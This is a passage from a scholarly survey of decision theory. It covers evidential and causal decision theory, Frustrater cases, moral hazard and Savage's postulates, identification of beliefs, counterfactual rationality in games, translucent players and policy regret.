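
In Skyrms's model, changes in x move the agent's credence about where Death is, but her conditional credences, which reflect how well Death predicts her, stay fixed. Huttegger lets the conditional credences change too. As the agent comes to understand her own beliefs and desires, much as in the tickle defence, her credences in a given state conditional on each act move closer together. If these credences become equal, EDT and CDT use the same weights.

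This works well for Newcomb's problem. EDT favours taking one box only while the gap between the agent's credences in the million given each choice is more than 0.1 percentage points. If the gap starts at 90 points and shrinks to zero, EDT recommends both boxes once the gap falls below that threshold, whatever her final credence in the million.

In Death in Damascus, what the agent should do depends on where her two conditional credences meet. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) shows this using the payoffs given above. The agent begins with a credence of 0.1 that Death will be in Aleppo given that she stays, and 0.9 given that she goes. If the credences meet at 0.5, staying scores 5 and going scores 4, so she should stay. If they meet at 0.1, staying scores 1 and going scores 8, so she should go. Huttegger's account leaves open whether they should meet at 0.5 or 0.1.

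Khan thinks it is plausible that the two credences meet halfway, because both initially reflect how reliable Death is and neither deserves more trust. EDT favours staying whenever they add up to more than 0.9. Moving them towards each other by equal amounts doesn't change their sum, so unless the sum is exactly 0.9, the agent ends up with whichever act EDT favoured at the start. At exactly 0.9, EDT ranks the two acts equally and her credence in going never changes.

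She would end up undecided at the causal theorist's equilibrium only if she followed a different path and arrived at exactly the right point at exactly the right time. Khan considers this reconciliation forced. An evidential decision theorist might reply that no reconciliation was needed, because staying in Damascus was the right answer.

Khan says Murder Lesion has a similar structure, but meeting halfway has a different effect there. The midpoint between the credences of 0.75 and 0.125 is 0.4375, which gives shooting a score of 1.25. An agent who began by following EDT and preferring to refrain would therefore end up shooting. If both credences had settled at 0.75, she would still refrain. She may learn by introspection that her choice is no further evidence about the lesion, but she still needs to know how likely she is to have it.

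Huttegger doesn't claim that deliberation always removes the correlation, and the limits of the tickle defence apply here too. Skyrms's nice demon case shows another limit. An agent who is certain that the demon never errs gives zero credence to a wrong forecast, so she would be willing to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the demon is wrong. If she later came to think an error possible, someone could sell the ticket back to her at a positive price, and she would lose money whether or not the demon was wrong. Skyrms uses this case to prove that no coherent process of deliberation in which conditional credences change continuously can make the evidential and causal scores agree in the end for every set of starting credences.

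### How updating on the act leads back to EDT

Egan's objection suggests a simple repair. If the agent knows that choosing an act will change her view of its effects, she could score each act by the view she expects to have once she has chosen it. In place of her present credence in "if I did a, s would obtain", she would use her credence in that conditional given that she does a:

P(a □→ s | a)

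In Murder Lesion, the agent's credence that she would hit the tyrant if she shot, conditional on her shooting, is only 0.25. Shooting therefore scores −5, as Egan wanted.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, explains why this repair fails. Gibbard and Harper's logic for counterfactuals implies that if the agent does a, then "if she did a, s would obtain" is true exactly when s is true. It follows that

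P(a □→ s | a) = P((a □→ s) and a)/P(a) = P(s and a)/P(a) = P(s | a)

The last expression is the weight that EDT uses, so the repaired theory gives the same advice as EDT in every decision. In Newcomb's problem it recommends taking one box, but Egan thought the agent should take both.

Gibbard and Harper also assume that there is always a fact about whether s would obtain if the agent did a. Lewis rejected this assumption, but Fusco shows that using Lewis's counterfactuals about chances instead doesn't help, because updating those on the act again produces P(s | a).

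The collapse doesn't affect ratifiability, because it applies only when the agent evaluates the same act she supposes she has chosen. This is also why U(a | a) in Jeffrey's test equals the evidential score of a. The test also compares that score with U(b | a), the score of a different act b on the supposition that she has chosen a, and EDT never makes that comparison.

A causal decision theorist could use Fusco's result to dismiss Egan's argument as EDT's usual reasoning in different terms. Fusco prefers a reply that questions the updating step. Some statements seem to change our beliefs in a way that ordinary conditioning doesn't capture. For instance, someone who learns that it might rain should give rain some credence, but no standard calculation produces that result. Fusco suggests that counterfactuals about chance may work similarly. If so, an agent who knows what she will do can't use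 ordinary conditioning to calculate her new credences in them.

### Predictors who set out to frustrate

Spencer and Wells go further than Egan and argue that it can be rational to choose a dominated act, even when the states are causally independent of it. They first describe a predictor called the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it predicted that the agent would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

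The boxes hold $100 between them, so their causal scores add up to 100. At least one must score 50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's 40. Yet someone who takes a box will probably find it empty. Suppose the Frustrater predicts correctly for nine in ten people who choose a box, and predicts the other box for the rest. Those people average $10, while anyone who takes the envelope gets $40. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help, because the agent ends up undecided between two boxes that each seem to be worth $50.

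A commuter could face a similar choice between two highways and a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. If other commuters think as she does, whichever highway she picks is probably the congested one, so she should take the ferry.

No act dominates in these examples, but some do in a variant by Spencer and Wells. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A Semi-Frustrater has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. It is 90% accurate about people who press with the right hand and 50% accurate about those who press with the left. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5.

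Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, whatever the boxes contain. But people who use their right hand average $5 + 0.1 × $100 = $15, while people who use their left hand average $50. Spencer and Wells think the agent should use her left hand and may press either button with it.

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, although this sounds like the case for taking one box. They give the usual reply that one-boxers do well because they had better options. But in the Semi-Frustrater's game, everyone has the same $105 available, so the left-handers must do better because they choose better.

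Spencer and Wells also explain the difference by what the agent can know. Someone who takes both boxes knows that no other option would have paid more, and she still knows this on the supposition that she takes both, which they call having *stable access*. The agent who plays against the Semi-Frustrater lacks it, because whichever button she settles on, she should think that the other box probably has the money. Spencer and Wells hold that facts about which act has the best results should guide an agent only if she has stable access to them. Their rule therefore requires taking both boxes, but it gives no guidance in Death in Damascus and Murder Lesion, where the agent can't stably know which act is best.

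The rule has an awkward consequence if the black button jams after the forecast, so that the agent can press only the white one. Using her right hand is now her best option, whatever is in the box, and she can know this stably. The rule therefore requires her to use her right hand, even if each hand is still just as strong a sign of the white box's contents. It is hard to see why losing the black button should change which hand she uses for the white one.

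Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, offers a less drastic reply for cases with a safe option. CDT prefers a box to the Frustrater's envelope only if the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent can reasonably prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Causal decision theorists can therefore either allow risk aversion and take the envelope, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and so reject the intuition that favours the envelope. However, ordinary risk aversion doesn't favour the left hand against the Semi-Frustrater, because the right hand pays $5 more in both the good case and the bad one.

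Other theorists want a rule whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up her mind. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that no plausible rule of this kind can satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. EDT's advice is stable when the conditional credences stay fixed, but it can violate P2, as it did when the walker chose a departure time. A causal decision theorist who wants stable advice in Damascus would also have to give up the principle.

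## Betting on events one can influence

Unlike the woman in Damascus, who can't change what is in Death's appointment book, a homeowner can do a lot to affect whether her house burns down, and fire insurance changes her reasons for doing so. The economist Jacques Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that a policy worth more than the property may invite negligence, if not arson. The policy then raises the chance of a fire above the one the insurer used to calculate the premium. This is the classic case of *moral hazard*, a situation in which a person can influence the probability of the events on which her payoff depends.

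An insurance policy is a kind of bet, and Savage's method uses a person's bets to infer how likely she thinks events are. Suppose she can act to change the probability of those events, and an observer sees which bets she accepts but not these actions. Her bets then depend on her power over the events as well as on her beliefs about them.

### The best odds she can arrange

Baccelli studies this problem using the example of the manager who bets on a promotion she decides herself, and adds two more promotions she can bet on. The three employees are here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana works for the manager, who can give Ana's promotion any probability from 0 to 1. Ben works for a colleague, and the manager's recommendations can give his promotion any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Cleo works for someone the manager doesn't know, so the manager can't affect Cleo's chance of promotion and puts it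 at 1/2.

Each side action, such as promoting Ana or praising Ben, gives the manager a probability measure π over the states. Let Π be the set of all the measures she can bring about. Suppose her side actions cost her nothing, and money is worth the same to her whoever gets promoted. For any bet f, she will choose the side action that makes f worth most, so the value of f is

v(f) = max over π in Π of Σₛ π(s) u(f(s))

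Offered two bets, she takes the one with the higher v.

If the manager is risk-neutral, she would pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if Ben is promoted, and the same for a ticket that pays $100 if he isn't. An observer who took these prices for probabilities would conclude that she is 75% confident of each outcome, which no single probability measure allows. For Ana, both prices are $100. The prices match the manager's beliefs only for Cleo, at $50 each. In general, her price for a ticket reflects the highest probability of the event that she can bring about.

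### Which of Savage's postulates she breaks

The manager's bets can violate P2, the principle that an outcome two acts share should not affect the choice between them. The table lists four bets and the average value of each, depending on what she does about Ana.

| | Cleo and Ana promoted | Only Cleo promoted | Only Ana promoted | Neither promoted | Average if she promotes Ana | Average if she doesn't |
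|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 | $45 | $15 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 | $20 | $40 |
| Bet 3 | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 | $30 | $50 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 | $5 | $75 |

Bets 1 and 2 have the same payoffs if Cleo isn't promoted, and so do bets 3 and 4. If Cleo is promoted, bet 3 pays the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. P2 therefore requires the manager to prefer bet 3 to bet 4 if she prefers bet 1 to bet 2. She violates P2 because she values bet 1 at $45 and bet 2 at $40, but bet 3 at $50 and bet 4 at $75.

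She has to decide about Ana before she knows what will happen to Cleo, so the shared payoffs affect that decision. In bets 3 and 4, these payoffs give her a strong reason not to promote Ana, and of the two, only bet 4 rewards that choice if Cleo is promoted. Similarly, the walker choosing a departure time violated P2 because her choice affected how likely the shared outcome was.

The violation doesn't depend on risk neutrality. If Ana is promoted, bet 1 offers equal chances of $50 and $40, while bet 2 offers at best equal chances of $50 and $30. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose bet 1 over bet 2 and, for similar reasons, bet 4 over bet 3. The violation also doesn't require the manager to have complete control. If we put Ben in Ana's place and treat his promotion as independent of Cleo's, the four bets are worth $37.50, $35, $45 and $57.50, and the resulting preferences still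 violate P2.

One might expect moral hazard to violate P4 as well. P4 says that which of two events she would rather stake a prize on should not depend on the prize, and a larger prize gives her more reason to interfere. Suppose she gets x if event E occurs and y otherwise, and prefers x to y. The value of the bet is

max over π in Π of {π(E)[u(x) − u(y)] + u(y)}

The difference in square brackets is positive, so she aims for the highest π(E) she can reach, whatever the prizes. She would therefore rather bet on Ana's promotion than on Ben's, and on Ben's than on Cleo's, whether the prize is one dollar or a million dollars.

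This argument assumes that her side actions take no effort. Suppose that making Ana's promotion certain takes effort she would pay $20 to avoid, and that a smaller chance takes proportionally less. If a correct bet pays $100 and an incorrect one pays nothing, betting on Ana is worth $80 and betting on Cleo $50, so she bets on Ana. If a correct bet pays $50 and an incorrect one $40, the extra $10 isn't worth the effort of promoting Ana. Betting on Ana is then worth $40 and betting on Cleo $45, so she bets on Cleo, which violates P4.

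P3 requires that someone who prefers one outcome to another still prefer it on the supposition of any event she doesn't consider virtually impossible. This can fail even when interfering with the event costs her nothing. The manager prefers $50 to nothing. But suppose she is offered two bets that both pay $100 if Ana isn't promoted, while if Ana is promoted, one pays $50 and the other pays nothing. She will be indifferent between them, because with either bet she will leave Ana in her current position and collect the $100. Yet she doesn't regard Ana's promotion as virtually impossible, since she would arrange it for a better prize.

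In this kind of failure, a strict preference turns into indifference but never reverses. It also requires an event whose probability she can reduce to zero, so Ben's promotion can't produce it. Baccelli concludes that an observer could distinguish costless moral hazard from state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome changes with the state. If influence is costly, however, either moral hazard or state-dependent utility could explain a violation of P4.

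### A manager or an optimist?

The rule for v(f) is the mirror image of maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. A maxmin agent goes by the lowest expected utility that any measure in her set gives a bet, and the manager goes by the highest. Reversing the sign of every utility turns one rule into the other:

max over π of Σₛ π(s) u(f(s)) = −min over π of Σₛ π(s)[−u(f(s))]

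This allows Baccelli to adapt Shiri Alon and Schmeidler's axioms for the maxmin rule. He keeps all but one, the axiom that averaging two bets can't make the manager worse off than the less preferred of them. She satisfies the opposite axiom. In the next table, the payoffs are in units of utility, and each payoff of the mixed bet is halfway between the corresponding payoffs of the other two.

| | Cleo and Ana promoted | Only Cleo promoted | Only Ana promoted | Neither promoted | Average if she promotes Ana | Average if she doesn't |
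|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Bet 6 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Mixed bet | 25 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 |

The manager values bets 5 and 6 at 45 each and the mixed bet at 30. Mixing reduces the differences between payoffs, and she benefits from those differences because she can choose which payoffs are likely. A maxmin agent with the same set of measures would value the three bets at 15, 10 and 27.5, and so would prefer the mixture as a hedge.

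A person with no influence over the outcome could bet exactly as the manager does. Suppose a gambler faces an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, thinks the chance of red could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and always assumes the chance most favourable to his bet. Like the manager betting on Ben, he would pay $75 for a ticket on either result. An observer who sees only the bets can't tell whether they come from optimism, as the gambler's do, or from the ability to make the favourable case happen, as the manager's do.

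### Is moral hazard incompatible with Savage's framework?

Joyce and Wakker warn against using Savage's framework when the agent can influence the states. Baccelli replies by separating the framework (states, outcomes and functions from states to outcomes) from the theory Savage built in it. The manager doesn't fit the theory, because she violates P2. But her bets are still functions from states to payoffs, and a specific set of axioms in the same framework describes her choices among them.

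This is a good reply for an observer who wants to describe how people bet. It helps the manager much less, because she still has to decide what to do about Ana. To decide, she needs to compare combinations of a bet and a side action, each with its own probabilities, as in the last two columns of the tables. The formula for v(f) scores a bet only after this comparison is complete, so the observer doesn't see that states depend on acts. The manager has to account for that dependence every time she works out a maximum.

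Nor can an observer assume that someone who satisfies all of Savage's postulates has no influence. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that if influence is costly, changes in probability and changes in utility can cancel out. Suppose a bet pays $49, $25 or $1 in three states. A risk-neutral person with credences of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 values it at $25. Someone else might work to shift the odds to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and have a utility for money, allowing for the effort, equal to its square root. The expected utility is then

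(12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5

which is the utility of $25, so this person also values the bet at $25. If the two effects offset each other in this way for every bet, both people will make the same choices, and both will satisfy Savage's postulates. A violation of P2 can be a sign of moral hazard, but the absence of violations is not evidence enough of act-state independence.

### The archer and the coin

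In the late 1950s, Drèze developed a theory of decisions in which people can influence the events they bet on. He illustrates it with an archer in an Olympic contest. If someone offers the archer $100,000 for losing, he can aim wide. To find out whether he would, Drèze proposes letting a coin toss decide whether the money is paid for winning or for losing, and asking whether the archer cares when the coin is tossed.

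Suppose a coin toss decides whether a contestant gets a prize for winning or for losing, and he has a 50% chance of winning if he tries. If the toss comes before the contest, he can try to win when the prize is for winning and lose on purpose when it is for losing. His chance of collecting is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If the toss comes afterwards, his chance is 0.5 whatever he does. He should therefore want the toss first, whereas someone who couldn't affect the result would have no reason to care. Drèze notes that tax offices choose which returns to audit only after people have filed them. If taxpayers knew beforehand who would be audited, the others wouldn't bother to keep detailed records.

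Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theory, which allows lotteries with known odds as prizes, has an axiom that the timing of the toss that decides which bet is on never matters. Drèze weakens this axiom to say that a person never strictly prefers a later toss. He also assumes that timing doesn't matter when the toss is between any bet and one that pays the same in every state. She has no reason to influence the state if the constant bet is on, so she can act as if the other bet were certain to be on.

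Drèze proves, with the usual further axioms, that the person's choices follow the maximum rule for some set of probability measures. The observer can therefore infer the set from her preferences without seeing any of her side actions. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, because she could choose between side actions at random. The theorem doesn't cover effort that is unpleasant in itself, or a nervous archer whose aim gets worse as the prize gets bigger, since what he can bring about depends on the bet.

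Drèze's theory includes conditional expected utility theory, the kind of theory that Luce and Krantz proposed, as a special case. According to Drèze and Rustichini (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences*, this special case describes agents who can choose which event will occur.

### Why bets alone don't reveal beliefs

Drèze and Karni think that influence over events can also help solve the problem of state-dependent utility. We saw with the umbrella's owner that an observer could double her credence in rain, rescale her utilities to compensate, and predict the same choices. The same can be done for any bettor. Let p(s) be her credence in each state, and let q(s) be any other credences that are positive wherever p(s) is. If the observer multiplies her utilities in state s by p(s)/q(s), then

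q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(x) = p(s) u(x)

so every bet keeps its expected utility. Baccelli points out that an observer could even attribute the same credences, say equal ones for every state, to all of Savage's agents, however differently they bet.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) discusses an example about currencies from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if a trade deal goes through and two dollars if it doesn't. A risk-neutral woman is indifferent between $100 if there is a deal and $100 if there isn't, and therefore also between £200 if there is a deal and £100 if there isn't. These preferences are consistent with two different credences in a deal. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases will infer a credence of one half, while an observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her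 in both cases will infer a credence of one third.

Rescaling is harder when the agent can influence the event. For the umbrella's owner, the observer multiplied the probability of rain by 2 and that of a dry day by 4/7. Now suppose the owner can also seed the clouds, at no cost, to raise the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.5. The same multipliers turn 0.5 and 0.5 into 1 and about 0.29, which add up to 1.29 and so can't be probabilities. Dividing both by 1.29 would make them add up to 1, but it would also lower the score of any bet she wins by seeding the clouds, relative to other bets, and the observer would then predict the wrong choices.

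Many sets of multipliers keep the total at 1 for a single probability measure, but if she can bring about several measures, the same multipliers have to work for all of them. If she can bring about as many linearly independent measures as there are states (so that none is a weighted sum of the others), every multiplier must equal 1. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, conclude that the observer can then identify the set of measures uniquely. Otherwise, the observer can identify it only partially. Drèze had already concluded in 1961, paradoxically, that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely only when she chooses that probability.

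### Karni's probabilities that depend on the action

Karni's *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2005) dispenses with states. His *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) replaces them with "effects", which determine what bets pay, as states do, but which the agent may be able to influence. A patient's effects might be having a heart attack or staying healthy. Her actions include dieting, and her bets include insurance policies. Before choosing, she may get a signal, such as a cholesterol test result. The observer sees both her actions and her bets. Karni considers her preferences among complete plans, which specify an action and a bet for each possible signal.

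If these preferences satisfy his axioms, then after signal x she values action a together with bet b at

Σ_θ P(θ | x, a) u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

Here θ is an effect, b(θ) is what the bet pays if θ occurs, and v(a) is the direct benefit or burden of the action. The value of money can vary with the effect, and the probability of the effect can vary with the action. Karni's theorem derives a separate probability function for each act from preferences, which Spohn had thought would be a great feat.

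Karni needs a way to identify a bet that leaves the patient equally well off whichever effect occurs. Savage assumes that a constant payoff does this. Karni objects that no choice could refute that assumption, and tries to identify the bet from the patient's behaviour instead.

Suppose a heart attack would lower the patient's utility by 10 units and dieting lowers it by 1. Dieting reduces her chance of a heart attack by 20 percentage points if her cholesterol is high and by 2 points if it is low. Without insurance, dieting is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1 after a test shows high cholesterol and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 after a test shows low cholesterol. Now suppose she has an insurance policy that would fully make up for a heart attack. Dieting is then worth −1 after either result, because she gains nothing by preventing a heart attack. When the test result no longer affects how she compares any of her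 actions, the observer can infer that the policy makes her utility the same with or without a heart attack. Policies like this provide the fixed scale that dollars and pounds couldn't, and the observer can then infer her probabilities from her other choices.

These probabilities are unique only if her actions make enough difference. As with seeding the clouds, for every way of rescaling the effects there must be some signal after which the average multiplier differs between two actions. The observer must also know how she ranks plans that she may never get to carry out. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) shows that even when actions are hidden and costly, choices between contracts can reveal both parameters of a simplified model, a cost function and an unbounded utility function. These choices only partially identify the standard model, which describes the person's possible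 efforts, their costs and their effects separately.

### Two objections

Baccelli denies that influence is enough to solve the problem, for two reasons. The first is mathematical. Drèze and Rustichini say that the set of measures is unique if and only if the agent believes she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states, which a chess game can illustrate. Bolder play makes a draw less likely, but the player always thinks she is as likely to win as to lose. If p is her chance of winning, her probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are p, 1 − 2p and p, so she changes all three by changing p.

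An observer can nevertheless multiply these probabilities by 1/2, 1 and 3/2, which gives p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2, and these still add up to 1 for every value of p. If the observer also multiplies the bettor's utilities by 2, 1 and 2/3, every bet has the same score as before. Her bets are consistent with her thinking either that she and her opponent are evenly matched or that she is three times as likely to lose as to win. She can change the probability of every state, but the probability measures she can bring about all lie on one line, so no three of them are linearly independent. This corrects Drèze and Rustichini's explanation of when influence is enough, though their condition on the number of measures still holds.

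Baccelli's other objection would apply even if the set were unique. Each measure in it describes what the manager thinks will happen if she acts in a certain way. The observer may learn that she can give Ben's promotion any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, but not how likely she thinks it is apart from anything she might do. To use her opinion in a decision of his own, the observer needs a single probability. The set gives him no principled way to pick one, so he faces a new identification problem. For Ana, it is doubtful that such a probability exists, since the event is the manager's own decision.

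This is a strong objection to the claim that influence recovers the single P(s) in Savage's formula, but it matters less if the observer wants to know how likely an event is under each act. A doctor advising Karni's patient needs her chance of a heart attack if she diets and her chance if she doesn't, just as the student needed 0.9 and 0.2. A figure that ignored what the patient was going to do would be less useful to both the doctor and the patient. In *Subjective Probabilities on a State Space* (2011), Karni later added a state space to his theory and claimed to define subjective probabilities on it from choices alone. Baccelli calls the paper important but notes that it greatly changes what a state is, and therefore what it means for a probability to be independent of action.

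Influence may not be necessary for identifying beliefs either. The rescaling fails because the same multipliers must work for several measures, and this is equally true of a maxmin agent who can't influence anything. Baccelli argues that if the assumptions behind the moral-hazard solution are acceptable, an observer can also identify the beliefs of some agents with no influence, provided they don't maximise ordinary expected utility. Beliefs remain hardest to identify for Savage's own agents, who have one measure each.

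For them, the main alternative is to ask about imaginary situations. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive probabilities and utilities together by adding the preferences a person would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. The umbrella's owner could say how she would choose if the chance of rain were exactly one half. Her answer would reveal how much she minds getting wet, and her actual choices would then reveal how likely she thinks rain is. Baccelli argued in 2017 that any complete solution to the problem has to use preferences that go beyond choices. An economist who accepts only observed behaviour as evidence can't use the owner's answer, but anyone who accepts it could also ask her directly how likely she thinks rain is.

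## Opponents and environments that respond to the chooser

The manager who bets on promotions works out how far she can influence each one before she accepts a bet. Many standard ways of scoring a choice omit that step and compare the choice with its alternatives while holding everything else fixed, even when an alternative would have changed what other people did or what the data looked like. Game theorists do this when they ask whether a player could gain by changing strategy. Designers of learning algorithms often do it too, when they evaluate an algorithm's performance and when they retrain a model on new data.

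### When one player changes strategy

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by a *unilateral deviation*, which is a switch to another strategy while all the others keep theirs. The two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves eight years. Both confessing is an equilibrium, because a prisoner who switched to silence would serve eight years instead of five. Both staying silent is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner could go free by confessing. When we test for an equilibrium this way, we treat the partner's strategy as a state and assume that it doesn't depend on what the prisoner does.

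Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave a reason for a player to expect the others to play their part of an equilibrium. He used Savage's theory, but with a very different idea of a state. Each of Aumann's states specifies what every player does, so the players' own acts have probabilities. A player knows her own action but usually not the others'. She is *Bayes rational* if, given her information, no other action would have given her a higher expected payoff.

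Aumann proved that if the players start from the same probabilities and are Bayes rational in every state, their actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. It is as if a mediator drew a combination of actions at random and privately told each player her part, and nobody could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed. His example is the game of chicken, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

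| | Other gives way | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator never picks the crash and gives each of the other three cells a probability of 1/3. A player who hears "give way" thinks the other player is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and driving on is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. A player who hears "drive on" knows that the other will give way, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Each player gets 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ in the only Nash equilibrium where both use the same strategy.

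The figure of 3.5 is based on the credences of someone who has heard "give way". If she had heard "drive on", she would have been certain that the other player would give way, but ignoring her instruction doesn't change what the other player heard. Aumann's model therefore allows a player's act to be evidence about the other players' acts, but holds their acts fixed when she considers deviating. Jeffrey's test for a ratifiable act makes the same comparison.

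If the state already includes what a player does, she may seem to have no choice. Aumann replied that the model describes an outside observer's uncertainty, and that the players can still do what they want. A more serious problem is that a state specifies what a player does but not what would have happened if she had done something else.

Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes how Board added the missing information in 2006. For each state and each strategy a player could choose, Board's model specifies the nearest state in which she chooses it. To evaluate a deviation, she considers each state she thinks may be the actual one and looks at what the others do in the nearest state in which she deviates. She is *causally rational* if she doesn't believe any deviation would have given her a higher expected payoff.

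Suppose a prisoner stays silent and is sure that her partner is silent too, but believes that her partner would have confessed if she had. She expects one year in prison for silence and five for confessing, so she is causally rational. She isn't Bayes rational, because Aumann's test holds her partner's silence fixed, and confessing would then get her zero years.

Board's main result is that the two kinds of rationality coincide if and only if each player believes the others' choices are causally independent of hers. She believes this when, in every state she considers possible, the others would have made the same choices whatever she had done. This is act-state independence with the other players' choices as the states, and Aumann's definition assumes it.

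The condition concerns what the player believes, and she may be wrong. Bonanno imagines someone who unknowingly plays against a computer that copies her choice. If she thinks her opponent will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect, although she would have done better by cooperating.

Some theorists regard independence as part of what the payoff table means. Bonanno quotes Stalnaker's view that in such a game, one player's choices "cannot influence the beliefs or the actions of the other players". On this view, a prisoner who thinks that confessing would have changed her partner's mind is mistaken about which game she is playing. Bonanno points out that her belief is logically coherent, so a critic has to appeal to how the game works. That appeal seems right for two people in separate rooms. The prisoner may have good evidence that her partner thinks as she does, but this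 evidence supports "if I confess, she has probably confessed too", not "if I had confessed, she would have as well".

### Players who can see through each other

Other people often find out what someone is planning. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Halpern and Pass describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued carries a penalty p. If the other firm's decision is held fixed, suing is always better by r. But each firm has to discuss its plans with its board, and a decision to sue has a probability ε of leaking in time for the other firm to sue as well.

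If neither firm was going to sue, a firm that changes its mind and sues can expect r − pε, where r is the gain from suing, p is the loss from being sued, and ε is the chance of a leak. It should therefore not sue if pε > r. If suing brings in $1 million and being sued costs $50 million, the firm should not sue when the chance of a leak is above 2%.

Suppose two prisoners both plan to stay silent, and each thinks that if she switched to confessing, her partner would notice with probability α and confess too. If she confessed, she would serve five years if her partner noticed and none otherwise, an average of 5α years. Silence would bring one year, so it is better if α is above 1/5. *Translucent Players* (2016) uses a detection probability of this kind to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

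A causal decision theorist can accept all this, because a leak lets one player's decision influence the other's, whereas a mere similarity in how two prisoners think does not.

One could object that if the other firm can react, the original table describes the wrong game, and the theorist should write down a longer one that includes the leak and the reaction. Halpern and Pass considered this, but a firm that hears of a leak may revise its plan, the revision may leak in turn, and this can continue without limit. It is also unclear what "intending to sue" means for a firm that may still change its mind. Halpern and Pass instead give each player a belief about the final result of all the reactions. This keeps the game small, but their theory places few limits on what a player may believe.

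Assuming rationality still rules out some strategies. Suppose that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would remain rational even if she deviated, and so on. If a player's deviation would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the strategies compatible with these assumptions are the *rationalizable* ones of standard game theory. A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about the other players, in which they also play best responses to beliefs of the same kind.

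Halpern and Pass proved that if the other players may respond in any way to a player's choice, a strategy has to survive a different process of elimination. Each step removes every strategy that some alternative superdominates, meaning that the strategy's best payoff is lower than the alternative's worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, staying silent survives because its best result is one year in prison and the worst result of confessing is five.

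The process can still settle some games completely. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the larger one receives an extra 0.5. If k is 10, naming 1 yields at most 1 and anything higher yields at least 1.5, so both players can rule out 1. Naming 2 then yields at most 2, and anything higher yields at least 2.5. After nine rounds only 10 is left, whatever either player believes about how the other would respond.

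An earlier approach, *program equilibrium*, makes the players completely transparent. Each submits a computer program that reads the other's program before it acts. A prisoner could submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to it and confesses otherwise. If both submit this program, both stay silent, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. Programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee for herself. Halpern and Pass's theory allows fewer outcomes, because a player can't expect the others to punish her in a way that would be irrational for them.

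### Regret when the opponent adapts

When people play repeatedly, nothing has to leak, since an opponent can respond to this round's choice in the next round. Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm in such settings by its *regret*, the difference between its total loss and the loss of the best single action in hindsight. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the actions it took. Let fₜ be its loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. Over T rounds, its regret is

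max over y of E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

where E stands for the expected value, since the algorithm may choose at random. The second sum replaces the action in each round with y but leaves all the earlier actions as they were. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. They proposed *policy regret* instead:

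E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Here the opponent responds to y from the start. If the opponent ignores past actions, the two measures are the same.

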